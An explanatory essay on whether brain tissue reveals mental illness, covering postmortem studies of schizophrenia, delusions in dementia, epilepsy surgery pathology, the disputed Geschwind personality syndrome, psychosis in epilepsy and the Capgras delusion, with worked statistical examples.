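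Stevens examined the brains of 28 patients with schizophrenia, all under 54, and of patients of similar age who had died with other psychiatric and neurological disorders or of ordinary illnesses. A stain for scar tissue showed excess scarring (gliosis) in 70% of the patients with schizophrenia. This would have been important, because gliosis usually forms where nerve cells have died. But the location of the scarring varied greatly from patient to patient, and she found no link between location and type of schizophrenia.

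Later work contradicted her. Powchik, Davidson and colleagues (1998), in *Postmortem studies in schizophrenia*, described 100 consecutive autopsies and concluded that schizophrenia has no classical pathology identifiable under a microscope. Many elderly patients with schizophrenia become severely impaired, but in most of those with dementia, the pathologists could not find a dementing disease that explained it. This is the reverse of the São Paulo cases, in which people had the lesions but no dementia. In 2011, Harrison, Lewis and Kleinman, in *Neuropathology of Schizophrenia*, cited strong evidence against a degenerative process, including the absence of scarring.

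The way doctors define schizophrenia probably makes brain lesions look rarer in the illness than they are. Before diagnosing it, doctors have to rule out other illnesses that could explain the symptoms, such as a brain tumour. Stevens quotes a pathologist named Ferraro, who asked at the Rome meeting whether doctors must change the diagnosis every time they find organic damage in a supposed schizophrenic. If they must, no lesion can ever be linked to schizophrenia, because every patient with a clear one is given a different diagnosis, much as patients with general paresis were separated from the rest of the insane. This still happens. Fujishiro and colleagues cite a series of 23 people with late-onset schizophrenia or delusional disorder, six of whom turned out at autopsy to have Lewy body disease. However, reclassification can't fully explain why lesions seem so rare, since most people with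 schizophrenia fall ill decades before such diseases are common.

### What researchers have found since

Researchers have good evidence that the brains of people with schizophrenia differ on average from other brains. Nafe, Arendt and Hattingen review the findings in *Morphological Alterations in Schizophrenia* (2025). The fluid-filled ventricles are larger and the cortex is thinner, both in scans and at autopsy. Most microscope studies find that nerve cells are packed about as densely as usual but have smaller cell bodies. One analysis of 413 patients and 415 controls found smaller cells in almost every part of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory.

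A cortex that is thinner but has not lost many cells has presumably lost some of the material between them. This material includes synapses, where nerve cells meet, and the stains used to reveal plaques and Lewy bodies do not show them. *Cortical Pyramidal Neurons Show a Selective Loss of New Synapses* (2017), an editorial, discusses research that used fluorescent labels to identify dendritic spines, the tiny knobs on which many synapses sit. Patients had 19% fewer spines in one layer of the auditory cortex, and all of the loss was among the smallest and least mature spines. The editorial puts the total loss of such synapses at 20% to 30% or more and calls the pathology "hardly subtle when studied with the right tools".

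The newest studies have conflicting results on this. Lorincz, Ashaber and Nusser (2025), in *Altered Molecular Composition of a Specific Subset of Prefrontal Cortical Excitatory Synapses*, compared brain tissue from six patients and nine controls and found no significant difference in the density or size of excitatory synapses. The patients did have fewer NMDA receptors, one kind of docking site for the transmitter glutamate, at synapses on one type of inhibitory cell. Chopra, Worhunsky and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread synaptic density loss in schizophrenia follows molecular and network architecture*, instead scanned living people, using a radioactive tracer that binds to a synaptic protein. Their 29 patients had lower synaptic density than 93 controls across much of the brain.

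The results may differ partly because of where each team looked. Chopra and colleagues found a much greater loss on the left side, while Lorincz and colleagues took all their tissue from one area on the right and measured overall synaptic density in its upper layers. Six patients are also too few to rule out a moderate loss.

### Counting nerve cells in 23 brains

Gaus, Popal and colleagues (2022), in *Reduced cortical neuron number and neuron density in schizophrenia*, re-examined whether people with schizophrenia have fewer nerve cells in the cortex. They used brains from 12 men with schizophrenia and 11 without it, collected between 1988 and 1994. Technicians had frozen both halves of each brain and sliced them from end to end. Three investigators, who did not know which brains came from patients, counted the nerve cells in a systematic random sample of tiny volumes and used the counts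 to estimate the total.

After adjustment for age, delay before autopsy and time in preservative, the patients had 14.9% fewer nerve cells in the cortex, and 21.1% fewer in one layer of area 24, a strip on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. These differences are large, but the only earlier count of the whole cortex that Gaus and colleagues knew of had found no difference.

The adjustments are a reason for caution. The estimated number of cells rose with the delay before autopsy and with the man's age. Nerve cells do not multiply after death, and nobody expects a man of 60 to have more of them than a man of 50, so these trends must come at least partly from the handling of the tissue or from chance in a small sample. The patients' bodies had waited longer for autopsy, 38 hours on average against 24, so correcting for the delay widened the gap between the groups. The groups also differed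 in time spent in preservative, because two of the control brains had been in it for about ten years.

Medication is harder to account for. All 12 patients had taken antipsychotic drugs, and nobody had a record of their lifetime doses. Nafe and colleagues report that grey matter shrinks more in patients who have taken more of these drugs or been ill for longer. Lifetime dose and length of illness are so closely linked that researchers have not been able to separate their effects. Scans of people who have never taken the drugs help a little. In one study, 20% of 163 untreated patients in their first episode already had the typical thinning, so drugs can't be responsible for all of it. The other 80% showed no significant change, and neither did 45% of 133 patients who had been ill for years.

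Even the diagnosis of schizophrenia can be in doubt. Kleinman and colleagues recall that when researchers at the US National Institute of Mental Health collected brains, they could not use about a third of the possible schizophrenia cases, because records and interviews did not confirm the diagnosis or because alcohol or drug use complicated the case. A pathologist can sometimes tell from brain tissue that a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease was wrong, but has to rely on the doctor's diagnosis for schizophrenia.

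### Why a group difference does not classify a person

Even if all these problems disappeared and a difference between the groups was beyond doubt, a pathologist might still be unable to tell which group a brain came from. Suppose a measurement follows a bell curve in both patients and healthy people, with the same spread, but the patients' average is half a standard deviation lower. (A standard deviation measures how widely individuals scatter around their average.) This figure is realistic, since Gaus and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of scans of 4,474 patients and 5,098 controls in which average cortical thickness differed by slightly more than that.

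If the pathologist receives equal numbers of brains from the two groups, her best single cut-off is halfway between the averages, a quarter of a standard deviation from each. The share of brains that she sorts correctly is the share of a bell curve that lies on the right side of that line:

Φ(0.5 / 2) = Φ(0.25) ≈ 0.60

Here Φ(x) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its average. Out of 100 patients, 60 fall below the cut-off and the pathologist identifies them correctly, but 40 out of 100 healthy people also fall below it and she mistakes them for patients. Tossing a coin would classify about half of each group correctly.

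Measuring more people makes researchers surer that the averages differ, but it doesn't reduce the overlap between the two curves. Identifying a patient's brain is even harder outside a study, because only about 1% of people have schizophrenia. By Bayes' rule, a brain from the general population that fell below the cut-off would have a 1.5% chance of having come from someone with schizophrenia.

A larger gap between the groups would make sorting more accurate. Gaus and colleagues found a shortage of cells in area 24 of one standard deviation, enough to sort 69% of brains correctly. Chopra and colleagues mapped differences in synaptic density that reached 1.47 standard deviations, enough for 77%, but the largest value in a whole map is likely to be an overestimate. The gap would have to be about 2.6 standard deviations to sort 90% correctly. Combining several independent measurements would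 also improve accuracy.

### Could a pathologist tell who was psychotic at death?

Schizophrenia often comes and goes, so two people with the same diagnosis may die in very different states of mind. De Picker, Mendez Victoriano and colleagues (2021), in *Immune environment of the brain in schizophrenia and during the psychotic episode*, looked for traces of this difference in brains from the Corsellis Collection, a British archive. According to their case records, 16 of the 37 people with schizophrenia or the closely related schizoaffective disorder had been psychotic in the month before they died, with delusions, hallucinations or grossly disorganised speech or behaviour, and 21 had not. The study also included 40 controls with no psychiatric or neurological history.

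The researchers stained part of the frontal lobe for proteins associated with the brain's immune cells, then measured how much of each image the stain covered without knowing whose brain it was. The stain for one of these proteins, Iba1, covered on average 2.8% of the grey matter in patients who had been psychotic, 1.8% in patients who had not, and 2.2% in controls. Individuals varied so much that the two groups of patients were only about 0.6 standard deviations apart, so a cut-off would again sort roughly six in ten correctly. The increase appeared mainly in older psychotic patients.

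There are other possible explanations for the immune findings. Infection or inflammation had killed 38% of the people with schizophrenia but only 15% of the controls, and either could activate immune cells in the brain. Antipsychotic drugs may also have had an effect, but the researchers could not reconstruct the doses. The controls were on average 14 years older at death, although most of the findings held when the researchers left out nine controls to make the groups more alike. De Picker and colleagues present the study as a source of hypotheses, which seems right. It is one of the few attempts to tell from dead tissue whether a person had recently been psychotic, and it did not distinguish people with delusions from people who heard voices.

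### What a dementia diagnosis reveals about delusions

Dementia is a fairer test because the pathologist at least knows which disease she is looking at. Gibson and colleagues asked relatives about delusions and hallucinations as well as memory.

| Disease found at autopsy | Brains | Had delusions | Had hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease only | 392 | 26% | 25% |
| Lewy body disease only | 112 | 16% | 22% |
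| Both | 70 | 33% | 41% |

A pathologist who found plaques and tangles and guessed that the person had been deluded would be wrong about three times out of four. She could improve on this by looking at where the damage was. Of people with Lewy bodies throughout the cortex, 45% had hallucinated, compared with 17% of those whose Lewy body disease was mainly limbic. For delusions, the figures were 33% and 14%. Damage to blood vessels roughly doubled the odds of delusions in people with Alzheimer's disease. But even with Lewy bodies throughout the cortex, two people in three had no delusions that their relatives knew of.

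Other studies give different rates. Ting, Hao and colleagues (2016), in *Clinicopathological correlation of psychosis and brain vascular changes in Alzheimer's disease*, found that 50 of 145 patients (34%) had been psychotic when last assessed, within a year of death. A review, *Advances in the Diagnosis and Management of Psychotic Symptoms in Neurodegenerative Diseases*, puts the rate of delusions in Alzheimer's disease at between 31% and 59%. The rate is similar in frontotemporal dementia, which damages the front and sides of the brain. *Semantic dementia* cites a series of 97 autopsied cases in which 32% had psychotic symptoms, and these occurred with every type of protein deposit.

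The rates vary partly because delusions don't last as long as plaques. In Alzheimer's disease, delusions typically appear in the middle stage and later fade, or the patient loses the words to express them. Relatives in the São Paulo study described each person's condition three months before death. A man who spent two years accusing his daughter of stealing, and then forgot about it, would count as free of delusions, though his brain at death would contain at least as many plaques as before.

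If the pathologist knew that a patient with Alzheimer's disease had had a delusion, she could make a reasonable guess at its theme, since delusions in that disease mostly concern persecution, theft or mistaken identity, such as Edwin's belief about Clara. But, as with general paresis, she would be relying on what other patients have told doctors. In an Australian clinic that Fujishiro and colleagues describe, 87% of 55 older people with delusional disorder believed that someone was persecuting them. To be useful there, a method of reading themes from brain tissue would have to be more accurate than guessing "persecution" for every patient.

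Fujishiro and colleagues also looked back at four autopsied patients whose Lewy body disease had begun with delusions in their fifties or sixties, long before any dementia. They suggest that Lewy bodies confined to a limited part of the brain may be enough to cause persistent delusions. If so, a pathologist could one day explain why such a person became deluded. To tell what the person believed, she would still need to find a difference in the tissue between, for example, a woman who feared her neighbours and one who feared her nurses. The São Paulo study could not have found such a difference, because it analysed delusions only as present or absent.

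## Does epilepsy leave a mark on the brain or the personality?

Epilepsy is a lasting tendency to have seizures, in which large numbers of nerve cells fire together abnormally. When drugs fail to control it, surgeons sometimes remove the part of the brain where the seizures seem to start. Unlike an autopsy, this lets doctors compare the tissue with recordings of its activity in the living patient and see whether the seizures stop. Some doctors have claimed that epilepsy in one part of the brain produces a recognisable personality, marked by religious intensity and a compulsion to write.

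### The hardened hippocampus

In 1825 Camille Bouchet and Jean-Baptiste Cazauvieilh, two junior doctors at the Salpêtrière, won a prize that Esquirol had founded for work on insanity. Their essay was about what epilepsy and insanity have in common. Walusinski (2018), in *Camille Bouchet (1801–1854), un aliéniste saint-simonien*, reports that they observed more than 300 patients with epilepsy and opened the brains of some who died. Of 18 brains, 11 were hardened, four were softened and three looked unremarkable. Bouchet and Cazauvieilh concluded that insanity comes from changes in the brain's grey matter and epilepsy from changes in the white matter, and that inflammation was responsible for both.

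That theory has not lasted, but some of the findings in their case notes still matter. One 31-year-old, epileptic since childhood, died after 13 convulsions and had a small, hard, greyish mass in the left Ammon's horn, an old name for the hippocampus. Four other patients had unusually firm white matter in the same structure. These are early descriptions of what doctors now call hippocampal sclerosis, a loss of nerve cells with scarring. Bouchet and Cazauvieilh recorded these changes among their other findings but drew no conclusion from them.

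Bouchet returned to the subject in his last paper, in 1853, which summarised 43 cases of epilepsy, 15 of them with hardening in one or both hippocampi. In a woman of 23 he found a pearly lump at the front of each hippocampus, like cartilage and too hard to crush. After nine patients in a row showed obvious hardening, some of the doctors working with him became convinced that it caused epilepsy. Bouchet told them they were wrong. Other patients had hardening elsewhere, and in some he could find nothing to explain the seizures, so he decided that epilepsy has no particular location in the brain.

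Bouchet's reasoning works only if epilepsy is a single disease with a single cause, and Walusinski points out that he had not separated seizures that begin in one part of the brain from those that involve all of it from the start. A lesion found in 15 of 43 patients may still explain the epilepsy in those 15, even though it can't explain the other 28 cases. Bayle had made the opposite mistake when he took inflamed membranes, a lesion that belonged to one form of insanity, and tried to explain most other forms with them. In 1868, Theodor Meynert argued that the hardened hippocampus could cause epilepsy.

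### What pathologists find after surgery

*Low-grade developmental and epilepsy associated brain tumors* (Slegers and Blumcke, 2020) lists what pathologists at the German reference centre for epilepsy surgery found in tissue from 6,747 patients.

| Main finding | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampal sclerosis alone | 2,144 | 31.8% |
| Tumour | 1,680 | 24.9% |
| Malformation from early development | 1,238 | 18.3% |
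| No specific lesion | 542 | 8.0% |
| Malformed blood vessels | 369 | 5.5% |
| Scar from injury or stroke | 344 | 5.1% |
| Hippocampal sclerosis with another lesion | 262 | 3.9% |
| Inflammation | 138 | 2.0% |
| Two other lesions together | 30 | 0.4% |

More than nine in ten patients therefore had a lesion that a pathologist could name, a far higher proportion than pathologists have managed with schizophrenia. But pathologists don't always agree on the name. Most of the tumours are slow-growing types that begin to cause seizures in childhood or adolescence, and when 18 observers classified 25 tumours of these types from digital slides, they agreed only 40% of the time. The series also can't show how good a sign of epilepsy any of these lesions is, because it has no comparison group. The asylum autopsies had the same limitation.

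The figure of 8% for patients with no specific lesion, some of whom had non-specific scarring, is probably too low for epilepsy in general, because surgeons prefer to operate when a scan shows something to remove. Kreidenhuber, Poppert and colleagues (2024), in *MEG in MRI-Negative Patients with Focal Epilepsy*, cite a group of 1,600 patients assessed for surgery. Of those with a visible lesion, 76% had an operation, compared with 29 of the 190 (15%) whose scans looked normal.

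Brain tissue can still be abnormal when a scan looks normal. Pathologists found distinct lesions in nine of those 29 patients, and eight of the nine might have been visible on a second look at the original scans. In a pooled analysis of 92 people who had surgery for temporal lobe epilepsy after a normal scan, only 17 had no abnormality under the microscope, while 44 had gliosis, the non-specific scarring that Stevens reported in schizophrenia.

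Patients do better after surgery if the pathologist finds a lesion. *Does etiology really matter for epilepsy surgery outcome?* (Jehi and Braun, 2021) discusses a study of 9,147 patients from 18 European countries. Two years after the operation, 71.5% of patients with hippocampal sclerosis and 77.5% of those with the slow-growing tumours were free of disabling seizures, compared with 53.5% of those with no lesion.

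Jehi and Braun attribute much of this gap to scans, which usually show tumours and scarred hippocampi clearly enough for the surgeon to know where to cut. Scans often miss the mildest malformations, which pathologists can see. Patients with these malformations did no better than patients with no lesion, and only 50% of them were free of disabling seizures. This suggests that a lesion improves the odds mainly by showing surgeons where to operate. A lesion can also mislead surgeons. Kreidenhuber and colleagues note that in rare cases, a lesion of a kind that often causes seizures is not the source of the patient's seizures.

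### How normal-looking tissue can produce seizures

In *Seizure outcomes of temporal lobe epilepsy surgery in patients with normal MRI*, Ivanovic, Larsson and colleagues (2017) reviewed the Oslo records of 263 people who had had surgery on one temporal lobe. They picked out 26 whose scans had looked normal and whose tissue was normal or nearly so. Of 20 hippocampi that surgeons removed, 17 were completely normal. The outer part of the temporal lobe was normal in 20 of the 26 patients. The changes in the other six were probably a reaction to electrodes that doctors had placed on the brain to find the source of the seizures, rather than to the epilepsy.

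The surgeons chose where to operate mainly from brain activity, using the form of the seizures, scans of blood flow and metabolism, and electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. Two years after surgery, 13 of the 26 patients had had no seizures, and another three had had no disabling ones. Nine of the ten patients whose seizures produced a well-localised discharge on scalp recordings had a good result, compared with seven of the other 16.

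There was no comparison group, but the typical patient had had epilepsy for almost twenty years, so it is unlikely that half of the patients would have recovered without surgery. The operations show that tissue can be necessary for a person's seizures and still look healthy under a microscope. They do not prove that the seizures began in that tissue, because most patients lost several centimetres of the temporal lobe, and removing that much also cuts the routes along which a seizure spreads.

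This is less strange than it sounds, because a seizure is an event in a network. Nerve cells excite one another, and inhibitory cells limit the excitation. Suppose that 100 cells fire and that each makes an average of 0.95 other cells fire in the next instant. After 20 rounds, about 36 cells are active and the number is still falling. If the average is 1.05 instead, about 265 are active after 20 rounds and the number is still growing. Real networks are much more complicated, but the example shows how a change of about a tenth in the average effect of one cell on the next can determine whether activity dies out or grows into a seizure. The stains that pathologists use on surgical specimens show cells and scars but do not measure the strength of connections.

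People without epilepsy can have seizures. In 1934 the psychiatrist Ladislas Meduna induced one in a man with catatonic schizophrenia to try to treat him. Doctors around the world were soon inducing seizures with the drug pentylenetetrazol, and later with electricity (Mula, Kanner and colleagues, 2025, *Epilepsy and psychosis*). Heavy drinkers can also have seizures when they stop drinking.

But someone with epilepsy has seizures repeatedly for years, often without any such provocation, so something lasting about the brain must be different, though it may be too fine to see with ordinary microscopy. Jehi and Braun describe 18 patients who had three or more operations because their seizures kept coming back. The tissue removed from each patient either received the same diagnosis every time or showed a specific lesion at first and later only non-specific scarring or no abnormality. Jehi and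 Braun suspect a cause, perhaps genetic, that microscopes do not reveal, in which case tissue that looks normal could still be abnormal in ways pathologists are not examining.

### A personality for temporal lobe epilepsy

The claim about personality concerns epilepsy that begins in the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, which contain the hippocampi. In *The interictal behavior syndrome of temporal lobe epilepsy*, Waxman and Geschwind (1975) described a distinct pattern of behaviour that many of these patients showed between seizures. It included religiosity, changes in sexual behaviour, and extensive, sometimes compulsive, writing or drawing. They thought this combination might be very useful in diagnosis. Doctors now call it Geschwind syndrome, and usually add viscosity, a clinging, over-detailed way of talking.

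Norman Geschwind, a neurologist in Boston, argued for his theory of the cause by elimination in an editorial, *Behavioural changes in temporal lobe epilepsy* (1979). He ruled out drugs because many patients had the traits when doctors first met them, and people who took the same drugs for other epilepsies rarely did. He thought the stress of illness was an unlikely cause because the traits could appear before the first recognised seizure. The seizures themselves did not seem to matter much either, since patients with more seizures did not have more marked personalities. Geschwind also doubted that damage to the temporal lobe was the cause, because patients often improved after surgeons removed the front of the lobe, which made the damage larger.

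This left what Geschwind called the spike focus, a patch of brain that gives off brief abnormal discharges even between seizures. He suggested that it acts like an electrode, repeatedly stimulating the limbic structures that deal with emotion until they respond too strongly to everything. Ordinary events then take on great significance. On this theory, abnormal activity causes the personality, and a pathologist could not see that activity in dead tissue.

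The step about surgery is the weakest. Geschwind acknowledged that nobody had done a controlled study of it, so he was relying on impressions from published reports. Surgery also removes both the abnormal tissue and its discharges, so we can't tell from any improvement afterwards which one had caused the harm.

Bear and Fedio had already tried to measure the syndrome in *Quantitative Analysis of Interictal Behavior in Temporal Lobe Epilepsy* (1977). They compared patients who had an epileptic focus in one temporal lobe with healthy people and with patients who had neuromuscular disorders. The subjects rated themselves on 18 traits using a questionnaire now known as the Bear-Fedio inventory, and observers rated them using an equivalent version. The patients with epilepsy described themselves as humourless, dependent and obsessional, while the observers picked out their circumstantiality, a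 way of talking that includes every detail before reaching the point.

Bear and Fedio also reported that patients with a seizure focus on the right side of the brain tended towards emotional traits, and those with one on the left towards a preoccupation with ideas. If this finding were reliable, we could learn something about a person's character, the third of the four levels, from a recording of the brain's electrical activity.

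### Does the inventory measure epilepsy or unhappiness?

The study had no patients with other kinds of epilepsy and none with psychiatric illness, so the differences it found might be due to having any sort of epilepsy, or to being anxious and miserable. An earlier study, *Further Psychiatric Investigations of Patients with Temporal and Nontemporal Lobe Epilepsy*, had made the first of these comparisons, using a modified double-blind method to evaluate 50 patients with temporal lobe epilepsy and 50 with other seizure disorders. It found the supposedly characteristic mental symptoms in some patients of both groups, and concluded that these symptoms could not be used to distinguish the groups.

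Geschwind replied that researchers with such negative findings had looked for psychiatric disorder in general, not for his syndrome. He said most doctors do not ask their patients whether they write poetry or keep a diary. His objection was fair, and in 1982 Bear, Levin and colleagues ran a better test. Interviewers who did not know the diagnoses rated patients in psychiatric hospitals who had temporal lobe epilepsy, other epilepsies or psychiatric illness alone. The temporal lobe group again stood out for religious and philosophical interests, deepened emotions, circumstantiality and a wish for company. This is the best evidence for the syndrome, although patients ill enough to be in a psychiatric hospital may not be typical of people with temporal lobe epilepsy.

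Later studies with the inventory have mostly been disappointing. Preiss and Kolínová (2009), in *Epilepsy and Personality According to Bear-Fedio Inventory*, gave it to 127 Czech patients. The 49 with temporal lobe epilepsy scored higher than the others on only one scale, obsessionalism. With 18 scales and the usual 5% threshold, about one such difference would turn up by chance. Preiss and Kolínová also found no difference between patients with abnormal activity on the left side of the brain and those with it on the right, but these groups had only 15 and 10 patients, so the study could have missed all but a large difference. Scores on many of the scales rose and fell with how bad the patients felt and how many social problems they had.

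If the inventory mainly measures distress, people with a different distressing condition should score just as high. *Comparison of personality characteristics on the bear-fedio inventory between patients with epilepsy* (2012) tested this by comparing 41 people with temporal lobe epilepsy to 37 with psychogenic seizures, which look like epileptic seizures but do not come from epileptic discharges. The two groups scored about the same, except that more of the patients with epilepsy reported at least one sign of copious writing.

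The psychiatrist Dietrich Blumer defended the syndrome in *Evidence supporting the temporal lobe epilepsy personality syndrome* (1999). He wrote that these patients have a serious, highly ethical and spiritual manner that doctors do not see in anyone else. But he described the changes as subtle in most patients and accepted that the inventory would need modification before it could measure them properly. He may be right, but this makes the syndrome hard to test. Experienced clinicians might notice something that a questionnaire misses. However, they also know which of their patients have epilepsy, and may be more likely to remember those who write at length about religion.

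A few researchers have looked for signs of the syndrome in brain structure. A 2003 study of people with temporal lobe epilepsy and severe wasting of both hippocampi, *Psychopathological profile in patients with severe bilateral hippocampal atrophy*, presented its results as possible evidence for Geschwind syndrome, with a question mark in the title. Wuerfel and colleagues then reported that religiosity in patients with drug-resistant epilepsy was associated with the volume of the hippocampus, but not with that of the amygdala, a neighbouring structure important for emotion. These findings do not fit easily with Geschwind's own theory, which attributed the syndrome to discharges rather than damage. An association across a group of patients also would not allow anyone to identify the religious ones from their scans, just as thinner cortex does not identify people with schizophrenia.

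Recent work has not settled the question. Some researchers now treat the traits as separate changes that need not occur together. *Behavioural subphenotypes and their anatomic correlates in neurodegenerative disease* supports this view with evidence from dementia. Copious writing went with compulsive puzzle-solving and excessive attention to detail, and this cluster was associated mainly with changes in the temporal lobes. Dogmatism was moderately linked to the cluster, but loss of sexual interest was not strongly linked to it. Temporal lobe disease probably makes some people write a great deal, but there is much less reason to think it produces a whole character.

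### Religious change without a particular religion

Religious experience in epilepsy is easier to establish when it comes with seizures. Bazarra Castro, Martínez Macho and colleagues (2026) report in their review, *Exploring the Neural Pathways of Faith*, that between 0.4% and 3.1% of patients with focal epilepsy, which starts in one part of the brain, have religious experiences during a seizure. They may feel certain that a divine being is beside them, see angels or sacred symbols, or feel at one with the universe. About 1.3% of patients with epilepsy, and 2.2% of those with temporal lobe epilepsy, have such experiences in the hours or days after a seizure. Patients may not mention these experiences unless a doctor asks, so the true rates may be higher.

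Bazarra Castro and colleagues describe a patient of their own who had a tumour of the brain's membranes and episodes of intense religious conviction. Scans showed an alteration in the right uncinate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that links the temporal lobe with the front of the brain. The researchers suggest that this pathway helps give experiences emotional meaning. They recognise that one patient can't establish this; many people with altered fibres there also have no religious experiences.

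The link with religion, if real, is not specific to any creed. Doctors have described the change in patients of many faiths, and it can be a conversion from one faith to another. Geschwind's list of traits also includes a lack of religious feeling, if the patient argues for it strongly. *Epilepsy and the "dark" literature of the Greek novelist Demosthenes Voutyras*, a recent article on a writer with epilepsy, mentions patients whose religious preoccupation took the form of deeply felt atheism.

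This may be a fair description of people who have become unusually concerned with ultimate questions. But it makes the claim harder to refute, because a devout patient and a militant unbeliever both count as evidence for it. It also limits what anyone could infer from the brain, since someone who correctly deduced from a spike focus that a patient cared intensely about God would still not know whether the patient believed in God.

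### Who develops psychosis?

A small minority of people with epilepsy develop psychosis. Clancy, Clarke and colleagues (2014) pooled the published studies in *The prevalence of psychosis in epilepsy* and put the proportion at about 6%. Later reviews disagree about how much epilepsy raises the risk. Mula and colleagues say that epilepsy almost triples the risk and that temporal lobe epilepsy multiplies it by eight, while *Neuropsychiatry revisited* gives a multiple of 7.8 for epilepsy as a whole.

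The timing of the psychosis varies. In postictal psychosis, a person has a cluster of seizures, seems normal for a day or two, and then becomes agitated or ecstatic, often with mystical or religious delusions. The episode lasts about ten days on average. Interictal psychosis is not tied to seizures in this way and tends to be chronic. About one case in seven is clearly linked to an epilepsy drug and clears up when the patient stops taking it. In a puzzling condition called forced normalisation, patients become disturbed just when their seizures come under control. A scarred hippocampus does not heal in ten days, so a lesion can at most explain why someone is prone to such episodes, not why one begins or ends.

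To find out which lesions make people prone to psychosis, Roberts, Done and colleagues, in *A "Mock up" of schizophrenia*, analysed 249 cases in which surgeons had removed part of a temporal lobe. Psychosis resembling schizophrenia was more common in patients whose lesions dated from before or around birth, affected nerve cells on the inner side of the lobe, and led to seizures early in life. It was most strongly associated with gangliogliomas, tumours that contain abnormal nerve cells. About 20% of the psychotic patients had one, compared with 4% of all the cases.

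Gangliogliomas were five times as common in the psychotic patients as in the whole series, so by Bayes' rule a patient with one was five times as likely to be psychotic as the average patient. If 6% of all patients become psychotic, about 30% of those with a ganglioglioma would. Even so, a pathologist who predicted psychosis from the tumour would be wrong more than twice as often as right, and would miss the four in five psychotic patients who did not have one. Hippocampal sclerosis did not help predict psychosis, since it was slightly less common in the psychotic patients than in the whole series.

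The systematic review *Risk Factors for Psychosis Secondary to Temporal Lobe Epilepsy* includes other studies of the hippocampus, and their results conflict. An Argentine team that compared 63 psychotic patients with 60 others found that psychosis was associated with hippocampal sclerosis on both sides of the brain, but not on only one side. A Japanese team did find an association with sclerosis on one side. A Brazilian study of 73 patients found no association with sclerosis on both sides, and two British studies found that psychotic patients had hippocampi of normal size for people with temporal lobe epilepsy. Many of the studies in the review had fewer than 30 psychotic patients and tested a long list of possible factors, so some of the positive results are probably due to chance.

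A patient's history seems to be more informative than a brain scan. *Postictal Psychosis in Epilepsy* screened 3,288 people with epilepsy and compared the 49 who had had psychosis after seizures with 98 patients of similar age and with the same type of epilepsy who had never been psychotic. The odds of having seizures in clusters were 7.6 times as high in the psychotic group, and the odds of a family history of psychiatric illness were 5.2 times as high. Abnormal discharges from the right temporal lobe were also more common in that group. Brain scans showed no difference between the groups.

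Where the seizures start also seems to have little effect on what the psychosis is like. Tarrada (2025), in *When epilepsy triggers psychosis*, notes that postictal psychosis takes roughly the same form wherever in the brain the seizures begin, and suggests that it depends on a common network. *Redefining the practical roles of psychiatrists in epilepsy care* reports that controlled studies with standard rating scales have found no clear difference in kind between the chronic form and schizophrenia, although early writers thought the chronic form was milder and more religious. So two patients can have much the same symptoms even though one has a temporal lobe tumour and the other has no lesion that a pathologist would find.

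Psychosis can also come before epilepsy. Mula and colleagues cite a Swedish study in which people who had been in hospital with psychosis more than two years earlier had 2.3 times the usual odds of a first unprovoked seizure. Those later seizures cannot have caused the psychosis, which suggests that the two conditions share a cause, perhaps in the genes or early brain development. Bouchet and Cazauvieilh were probably right to look for a shared cause, though nobody has identified it yet.

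## Does brain damage determine what a deluded person believes?

The place where epileptic seizures begin seems to have little effect on what a patient believes during a psychosis. The Capgras delusion, the belief that a double has replaced a loved one, may be easier to trace to a damaged part of the brain. Its theme is narrow, and psychologists have a detailed theory of how a fault in recognising faces could lead to it.

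### A familiar face without the usual feeling

The theory began with research on prosopagnosia, a disorder in which people cannot recognise faces, even those of people they know well. Researchers found that these patients' skin still conducted more electricity when they saw familiar faces, a sign of the slight sweating that emotion causes. According to Currell, Werbeloff and colleagues (2019) in *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series*, this finding led psychologists to propose two routes to recognising a face, one that gives conscious knowledge of who the person is and another that produces an emotional response.

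The psychologists Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young predicted that people with the Capgras delusion would have the reverse fault, knowing whose face they were looking at but showing no skin response to it. Tests on a handful of patients later confirmed this. A man with this fault would see that the woman in his kitchen looked exactly like his wife, but would not feel what he normally felt on seeing her. Bortolotti and Miyazono quote Ellis and Young's suggestion that patients explain the experience by deciding that the person is an impostor, a robot or "whatever extant technology may suggest".

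Brain damage in other patients can also disrupt one route and spare the other. *Nature and extent of person recognition impairments associated with Capgras syndrome in Lewy body dementia* (Fiacconi, Barkley and colleagues, 2014) describes studies of people with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes. These patients recognised faces but had lost the skin response, while people with damage to both sides further back, in the occipital and temporal lobes, had the response but could not recognise the faces.

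If this theory is right, a pathologist who found that a stroke had cut the emotional route would have reason to suspect a delusion about impostors rather than one about poison or God. She would have inferred the delusion's theme, the third of the four levels, from the lesion.

### Why the missing response is not enough

However, people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex do not develop the Capgras delusion. Their skin responds no more to familiar faces than to strangers' faces, yet they still believe that their wives are their wives. Many psychologists therefore hold a two-factor theory, in which a delusion requires both an odd experience and a failure to reject the odd explanation it suggests. According to Bortolotti and Miyazono, the experience explains the content of the delusion, and the failure explains why the person adopts or keeps the belief.

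This argument works only if the two groups of patients, whose skin responses are similar, also have similar experiences. They may not, because a skin response measures sweating, not what a patient experiences when he sees his wife. The psychologist Brendan Maher held that delusions are normal attempts to explain abnormal experiences. A follower of his could reply that Capgras patients reason soundly but have a stranger experience than the other group.

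Supporters of the two-factor theory disagree about what the second factor is. Max Coltheart and colleagues think the patient arrives at the idea of an impostor reasonably, and that the fault lies in keeping it despite growing evidence against it. Tony Stone and Young, and separately Ryan McKay, think the patient's reasoning is already biased when he adopts the idea.

A rough calculation supports the second view. Suppose a man would normally put the chance that a double has replaced his wife at one in a million, and that he is a thousand times as likely to feel no emotional response to a double as to his wife. By Bayes' rule, the missing response raises the probability of a double only to about one in a thousand. To make a double as probable as his wife, the missing response would have to be a million times as likely with a double. A more ordinary explanation, that something has gone wrong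 with him, accounts for the missing response just as well. Unless the experience is overwhelming, a man who concludes that his wife has been replaced has probably given too little weight to how rare doubles are.

Many patients with Capgras and other delusions have damage to the right prefrontal cortex, so some researchers suspect that this damage impairs a general ability to reject implausible ideas. But that impairment could sustain a belief that food is poisoned as easily as a belief that a relative has been replaced by a double, so a pathologist who found the damage could not tell from it what the patient had believed.

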